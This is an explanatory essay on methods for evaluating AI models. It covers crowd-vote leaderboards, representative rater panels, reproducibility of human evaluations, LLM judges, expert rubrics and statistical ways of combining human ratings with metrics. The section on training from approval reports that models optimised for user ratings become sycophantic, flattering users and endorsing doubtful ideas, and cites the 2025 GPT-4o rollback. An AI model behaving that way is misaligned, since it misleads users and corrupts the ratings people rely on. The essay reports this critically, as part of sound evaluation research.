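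LMArena attributes the larger gaps to expert users' higher standards, but its *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* says that the prompts are only "estimated to be asked by" people at the forefront of their field. The voter may not be an expert, since a student can paste in a question from a doctoral exam and choose the answer that looks more thorough. The results for GPT-4 and Llama also show that difficult prompts can widen the gap between models even if the judge stays the same.

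On a rival platform, Scale Labs took users' most recent job titles from their résumés and sorted them into 12 groups of professions. This comes closer to identifying expert voters, although they are experts only on prompts from their own field.

### A panel instead of volunteers

Chiang and colleagues expected most Arena users to be hobbyists and researchers, who may want different things from a chatbot than the general public does. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through their employer, Prolific, which supplies paid participants. They balanced the sample across 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to match census data. Participants chose their own topic and had to exchange at least three messages with two anonymous models before judging them.

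Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

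Each group made only about 1,800 to 2,600 comparisons across all 28 models, so some of these shifts are probably due to chance. But chance should affect all three characteristics, so it is unlikely to be the only reason age stands out. A ranking from a website with mostly young users could therefore mislead a company whose customers are retired.

Even a representative panel can't judge qualities its members can't observe. Participants called a tie in 10% of comparisons when asked which model was better overall, but in 65% when asked about trust, ethics and safety, perhaps because an ordinary conversation rarely tests these qualities.

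### Training on approval

Companies also train models on people's approval, which makes the raters' biases more serious. If users slightly prefer agreeable answers, an agreeable model gains a few places in a ranking. But a model trained to maximise approval will learn to agree more and more, as long as this raises its ratings. This leads to sycophancy, where the model tells users what they want to hear.

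Petrova and colleagues cite a study in which people favoured answers that matched their own stance more than advanced language models did, and were less sensitive to errors. In another study they cite, human raters under-reported factual errors and favoured an assertive tone. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined data that companies use for training. They found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, and that people sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

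OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse their doubtful ideas. OpenAI said the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

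Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead anyway because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The users probably did like it, but their approval was a poor guide to whether the update was good for them.

The ratings came from ChatGPT, not the Arena. Flattery may be somewhat less effective in the Arena because voters see two answers, and one may point out a flaw in a business plan that the other praises. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up button usually has no second answer for comparison.

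### The case for users' votes

Users' votes have advantages over a fixed test. People bring new questions every day, so a model can't have memorised the answers. They also ask for things they want, and the person who asked for a birthday message to a sister is the best judge of whether it suits her. Clear formatting and a friendly tone help make an answer useful, so a ranking that completely removed their effect would ignore something users value.

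The comparisons also seem to hold up as people's expectations rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose even among votes by the same person, and prompt difficulty did not explain the increase. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

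A rising Arena score shows that people prefer a model to its rivals, but not that they are more satisfied than before. Models improved enough over the period that a typical one from the end would be expected to beat a typical one from the start 78% of the time. Yet users rejected both answers about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%).

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well models handle long tasks with real consequences. This is a fair criticism for conversations that average 1.3 turns, but persuasiveness matters less when users can check the result. For example, users can try a spreadsheet formula before voting, but if they ask whether two medicines are safe together, they usually have to judge the answer by how convincing it sounds.

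## When should human ratings replace automatic metrics?

Human ratings should replace an automatic metric when the quality being measured is a person's reaction, or when judging it takes knowledge that nobody has turned into rules. Most products also have requirements that a program can check better than any rater. For qualities in between, researchers can combine a few human ratings with many automatic scores.

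### The case for asking people

A metric for tone or style is useful only if it predicts how people would react. Ratings from the intended audience measure that reaction directly. A chatbot that users find patronising has a tone problem, even if it scores well on a politeness metric.

People also notice faults that nobody thought to look for. The automatic measures in the House-GAN study did not check for balconies reachable only through bathrooms, but the architects rated a layout with this fault below the real plan. Once someone spots such a fault, a programmer can often write a rule for it. Human ratings are therefore most valuable for new kinds of systems, whose typical faults are still unknown.

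### The case against

Human ratings are slow and expensive. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser (2024), in *ReproHum #0927-03*, collected three votes on each of 960 pairs of short texts, which a program could score in minutes. The 96 participants needed about 20 hours in total, but data collection ran for two months.

Raters' standards also change over time, as they did among Chatbot Arena users, so a 4 out of 5 from last year may not mean the same as a 4 today. This affects pairwise comparisons less.

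Some raters also lack the knowledge the task requires. On Chinese–English translation, automatic metrics agreed with professional translators more closely than crowd workers did, so replacing those metrics with crowd ratings would have made the evaluation worse and more expensive.

The most serious objection is that a second group of raters may not reach the same result.

### Repeating human evaluations

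ReproHum is a project in which research groups repeat published human evaluations of text. In its first round, many repetitions were impossible because papers left out details, the experiments had flaws or the original researchers did not answer questions. The groups repeated six evaluations and found major flaws in all six. The coordinators then planned a second round of 16 studies, with two institutions independently repeating each one.

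Dinkar and colleagues' study was part of that round, and it failed to reproduce the original result. The original study tested DExperts, a method for steering a language model away from toxic text. Crowd workers saw a prompt with two continuations and chose the more fluent one or called them equal. They preferred DExperts in 26% to 37% of comparisons, depending on which of four other systems it was compared with. In the repeat study, raters preferred DExperts in 39% to 47% of comparisons and called fewer ties.

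Dinkar and colleagues note that the two sets of results did not correlate significantly. That test is weak evidence, because with only four comparisons even a perfect match in their order would have had a p-value of 0.08. Other evidence is stronger. Agreement between raters was very low, with an average α of 0.13. When the researchers used 20 raters instead of 3 for 120 of the pairs, the result against one of the four systems reversed. Seven people repeated the task about a month later, and their new answers agreed only moderately with their old ones (α = 0.46).

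The instructions may partly explain why raters disagreed. They defined a fluent sentence as one that is grammatically correct and coherent, but did not explain "coherent". In one example, the prompt was about a man stopped for speeding, and the instructions marked a continuation about Star Wars as more fluent than one about traffic. A reader could reasonably have chosen the one about traffic. But a more detailed definition did not clearly improve agreement.

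Researchers also successfully repeated an evaluation of three systems that write definitions of scientific terms. *ReproHum #0033-05* (Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team led by Li had new raters judge the fluency of the same definitions. The scores were lower overall, but the three systems ranked in the same order as before. A matching order among only three systems is weak evidence on its own, though a second team found the same pattern, with one system differing significantly from the other two.

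Florescu and colleagues themselves repeated a different part of that evaluation, in which two raters judged whether each of the 300 definitions contained a factual error. The table shows the share of definitions in which both raters found an error.

| System | Original | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

The original raters found a fourfold difference between the best and worst systems, and the new raters found almost none. Both pairs judged the same 100 definitions per system, so chance in the choice of definitions can't explain the disagreement. Either pair could have been wrong. The original raters were researchers from the original paper, and they found the system it introduced to be the most accurate. The new raters were two doctoral students in psychology, who looked up some of the facts online.

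Florescu and colleagues also recruited raters with relevant training. Two medical students agreed more on the 174 medical definitions (α = 0.68) than the psychology students did on the full set (0.47). Two physics raters reached 0.79, but they judged only 42 definitions and marked nearly all of them wrong. They disagreed on one definition, and a second disagreement could have lowered α to 0.48.

A metric is more repeatable than a panel of raters, but it also repeats its errors. BLEU gives the translation with the wrong meal time the higher score on every run. Poor repeatability in human ratings is a reason to use more raters and clearer questions, but it justifies switching to a metric only if the metric measures the right thing.

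### What language models can judge

An LLM judge may substitute well for people on one quality and poorly on another, even for the same text. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing*, Singh, Eyasir and colleagues (2026) had six language models write short stories to detailed briefs. One brief asked for a second-person story about an android who believes she is the last human alive, which had to include the phrase "cold silicon dawn" and end with her opening a room full of sleeping children. Each model wrote one version after seeing the whole brief and another after receiving it piece by piece.

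For 30 of these pairs, one volunteer compared the two stories without knowing which was which. The volunteer judged separately which story followed the brief better and which had better creative quality, each time choosing among five answers from "A clearly better" to "B clearly better". An LLM judge answered the same questions.

| Quality | Same direction | Weighted κ |
|---|---|---|
| Following the brief | 63% | 0.54 |
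| Creative quality | 40% | 0.08 |

The weighted κ penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. The sample is small, and the gap in the middle column is only seven of the thirty pairs. When the researchers swapped the order of the stories, the judge's verdict on creative quality stayed the same in 83% of pairs, so its disagreement with the volunteers reflected a fairly stable preference rather than random answers.

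With only one volunteer per pair, the low κ may also reflect how much people differ. In a separate part of the study, three people rated 100 stories, and their agreement was low for structure (α = 0.20) and close to zero for originality (α = 0.04). An LLM's scores for structure correlated at 0.63 with the average of the three ratings, which is close to the best possible result. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.20, the average of three has a reliability of 0.43 by the formula given earlier, so even a perfect prediction of the raters' shared judgment would correlate with that average at only about 0.66.

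The two results are compatible because the tasks differ in difficulty. The 100 stories came from six models of very different ability, and telling a strong model's story from a weak one's is easier than choosing between two stories by the same model. An LLM judge may therefore be adequate for sorting good writing from bad but unreliable for deciding whether a change to a model improved its prose.

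### Turning judgment into a rubric

Agreement is much higher when experts divide a judgment into factual yes-or-no questions. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, describe a Google DeepMind test of 200 professional tasks, such as producing a report on which council buildings are best suited to solar panels. For each task, an expert spent three to eight hours collecting the files, solving the task and writing a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer must meet. There are 71 criteria per task on average, each with a weight from 1 to 5. A second expert reviewed the task. The score is the weighted share of criteria met:

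score = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all weights

Three experts checked one answer for each of 50 tasks and gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. An automatic grader based on a language model agreed with them 96.2% of the time (κ = 0.91). The professionals in the GDPval study, who gave overall preferences, agreed much less often.

Singh, Yogin and colleagues attribute the near-unanimous agreement to criteria that directly state the expected value or required item. The psychology students in the ReproHum study also answered a factual yes-or-no question, but they had to find out the truth themselves, whereas in MKA the expert who wrote the rubric had already done so. The agreement study covered only criteria with weights of 3 to 5, so minor formatting checks might produce more disagreement.

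The automatic grader was more often too lenient than too strict. It passed about 7% of the criteria that the experts had failed, for example when an answer mentioned the right value but gave a different one as the final result.

Writing rubrics for the 200 tasks took experts 600 to 1,600 hours, at three to eight hours per task, but the grader can now apply them to every new model without further expert time.

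High agreement among raters shows that they apply the criteria in the same way, but not that the criteria are the right ones. Researchers could test the criteria by asking other experts which of two answers they prefer overall and checking whether the preferred answer has the higher rubric score.

A rubric leaves out faults that its writer did not expect and standards that experts can't put into words. It also divides the work into parts, although quality may depend on how they fit together. In 180 pairs from the story study, both stories met the same share of the brief's requirements, but an LLM judge rated the structure of the story written from the full brief 0.24 points higher on a five-point scale. A model that receives the ending last can add it without preparing for it in the plot, and the ending will still satisfy a checklist.

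Adding up the criteria can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a rubric for a diabetic client's meal plan has these four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Carbohydrate at each meal is within the prescribed range | 5 |
| Warns about low blood sugar | 5 |
| Stays within the weekly budget | 3 |
| Includes a shopping list | 2 |

A plan without the warning scores 10/15 (67%), the same as a plan that has the warning but is over budget and has no shopping list. The missing warning could be dangerous, whereas the other faults are merely inconvenient. Every plan should therefore have to meet the safety requirements, and the weighted score should be used only to compare plans that do.

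### Combining ratings and metrics

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use a metric to make human ratings go further instead of replacing them. People rate a random sample of the items, and the metric scores all of them. The estimated difference between systems A and B is

d = H + λ(M_rest − M_rated)

H is A's average lead in the human ratings. M_rated is its average lead on the same items according to the metric, and M_rest is its metric lead on the items nobody rated. The number λ sets how strongly the metric adjusts the human result.

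Suppose translators rate 100 of 1,000 sentences and put A ahead by 4 points. A's lead on the metric is 6 points for those 100 sentences but 5 for the other 900, which suggests that the sample happened to favour A. With a λ of 0.8, the estimate of A's lead is 4 + 0.8 × (5 − 6) = 3.2 points.

Suppose the metric overrates A by another 10 points on every sentence. A's two leads become 16 and 15, the difference between them is still −1, and the estimate is still 3.2. If the rated items are a random sample, M_rest and M_rated have the same expected value however biased the metric is. The adjustment therefore averages zero over many samples, and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. This no longer holds if researchers choose which items people rate, for example by sending them only the hard ones.

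The adjustment helps because it removes some of the luck of the sample. Let n be the number of rated items and N the number of unrated ones. Let σ_H and σ_M be the standard deviations, across items, of the human and metric score differences between the two systems, and r the correlation between those differences. The variance of the estimate is

Var(d) = σ_H²/n − 2λrσ_Hσ_M/n + λ²σ_M²(1/n + 1/N)

If N is much larger than n, the 1/N term is negligible. The variance is then lowest when λ = rσ_H/σ_M, which gives

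Var(d) = (1 − r²) × σ_H²/n

Human ratings alone have a variance of σ_H²/n. The combined method therefore reaches the same precision with (1 − r²)n ratings, a reduction of r². A correlation of 0.5 reduces the ratings needed by 25%, from 400 to 300, and a correlation of 0.8 reduces them by 64%, from 400 to 144. If the pool of unrated items is small, the reduction must be multiplied by N/(n + N). With 200 rated and 800 unrated items, a correlation of 0.5 gives a reduction of 20%.

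### Savings on real translations

Gao and colleagues calculated the savings for six sets of translations from the WMT competitions. They averaged the savings over all pairs of systems and assumed a large pool of unrated items.

| Languages and year | Best metric | Saving | Saving with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% |
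| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET | 9.3% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi | 10.1% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX | 12.4% | 4.3% |

Even the best metrics reduced the number of human ratings needed by less than a fifth. A metric can rank systems well and still save few ratings. For Japanese–English, the systems' average BLEU scores had a correlation of 0.94 with their average human scores, but using BLEU saved only 1.6% of the ratings. The saving depends on how well the metric predicts, for each sentence, which translation people will prefer and by how much.

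Metrics are worse at predicting the difference between two systems' human scores than at predicting the score of a single translation. Averaged over metrics and systems, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.43 for single scores but only 0.17 to 0.25 for differences. This is probably because a difficult sentence lowers both systems' scores, which a metric can predict fairly well, but subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. Even so, comparing both systems on the same sentences nearly always gave a more precise estimate than using different sentences for each.

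Combining human ratings with an automatic metric mainly protects against bias in the metric. When Gao and colleagues used the LLM judge GEMBA alone, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. When they added a few human ratings, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

The method needs more than a few ratings because researchers use them to estimate λ. In simulations with 20 rated items, the standard test wrongly found a difference between equal systems in 7% to 12% of cases instead of the intended 5%. A permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the observed differences to see how large a lead chance can produce, kept that rate close to 5%.

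Disagreement between raters also limits how many ratings a metric can save, because a metric can at best predict the part of a rating that raters share. If each item has one rating and agreement is α, r² can't be higher than about α. Where α is 0.2, even a perfect metric saves at most about 20% of the ratings. Saving 64% is possible only for questions on which people largely agree, and many of those may already be answerable with a rubric.

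*EnterpriseVal* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026), a proposal for testing AI systems in companies, uses a simpler version of the method. An LLM judge scores every output, and blinded experts grade a random subset. The formula fixes λ at 1. The estimate is still unbiased, but a weak judge can make it less precise than human ratings alone. If the human and LLM scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.25, the variance rises by 50%, so the company would need more expert ratings than if it had ignored the judge. Estimating λ from the data avoids this problem.

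Researchers could use lay ratings in place of the automatic metric, with lay raters judging every item and experts judging a random sample. The result would estimate the experts' preference, however much the lay raters differed from them. Whether this saves money depends on how strongly the two groups' ratings correlate and how much less the lay ratings cost.

### A decision procedure

Five questions, asked separately for each quality that matters, are enough to choose a method in most cases:

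1. **Can a program check the requirement?** If so, write the rule and keep raters' time for something else.
2. **Who bears the cost of an error?** This determines whose judgment counts and how thorough the evaluation has to be.
3. **Can a lay rater see the error?** If not, hire experts for that question.
4. **How large is the expected margin?** This determines how many votes the study needs and whether it is feasible.
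5. **Does the metric track the chosen raters?** A pilot can measure this. A useful metric can reduce the number of ratings, and one that has repeatedly picked the same winners as the raters can guide routine decisions between human studies.

Ali and colleagues propose a formula for the level of testing a system needs. They rate the system's autonomy from 0 to 4 and the consequences of its errors from 1 to 4, then average the two and round up. The flaw is that low autonomy can offset severe consequences. An assistant that only answers questions but could seriously harm customers gets level 2, the same as an agent that carries out several steps of harmless, reversible office work. Letting the consequences set a minimum level would be safer.

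They also let a metric count toward a decision only if graders agree with a κ of at least 0.6, and otherwise revise the rubric. This makes sense for factual accuracy, but for prose or tone it would exclude qualities that matter to users even though people's tastes differ.

Suppose a company has rewritten its chatbot's instructions to make it sound warmer. A program can check for banned phrases and excessive length, but not for warmth. A bad tone affects users, usually by mildly annoying them, and they can judge it themselves, so the raters should be lay people who resemble the users. The margin will probably be small. If 55% prefer the new version, the study needs about 1,050 independent votes for 90% power. An LLM judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the human votes would reduce the number needed by 9%, or about 95 votes. The company should also check that the warmer version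 has not become sycophantic.

Suppose a clinic wants to use a model to write meal plans for people with diabetes. A program can add up energy and carbohydrate from a food table and check for listed allergens. But a mistake in a plan could cause a medical emergency, and clients may not recognise the mistake. Dietitians should therefore judge safety, while clients can say whether they would cook and eat the meals.

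To judge safety, the clinic needs to know how often dangerous plans occur, which a win rate doesn't measure. If dietitians find no dangerous plans among n chosen at random, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n, so finding none in 300 means the rate is probably below 1%. This assumes that the dietitians catch every dangerous fault. *EnterpriseVal* also suggests planting known errors, which the clinic can do in some plans to measure how many the dietitians catch. If they catch 80%, the limit rises to about 1.25%.

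An LLM judge would not reduce the work much. In the dietitian study described earlier, GPT-4 with a standard prompt matched the dietitians' choice 64% of the time. If both answers were equally common, that agreement rate corresponds to a correlation of 0.28, which would reduce the work by about 8%. A newer model might do better, but the clinic would have to test it against its own dietitians first.

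Suppose a developer is choosing between two generators of apartment layouts. Programs can check room areas, windows, overlaps and requested connections between rooms, and reject plans with known faults, such as a balcony behind a bathroom. Residents will live with any remaining mistakes for years and can spot some of them, but an architect is more likely to see that the building's core is in the wrong place or that a corridor wastes space.

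If the developer would switch generators only for a clear improvement, such as a 70% win rate among architects, a small study is enough. With a within-rater correlation of 0.05, ten architects making about ten comparisons each give 90% power. Detecting a 60% win rate would require more architects. The developer can use Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to detect a generator that has started to produce badly distorted plans, and have the architects judge only the layouts that pass, but FID can't replace their votes.
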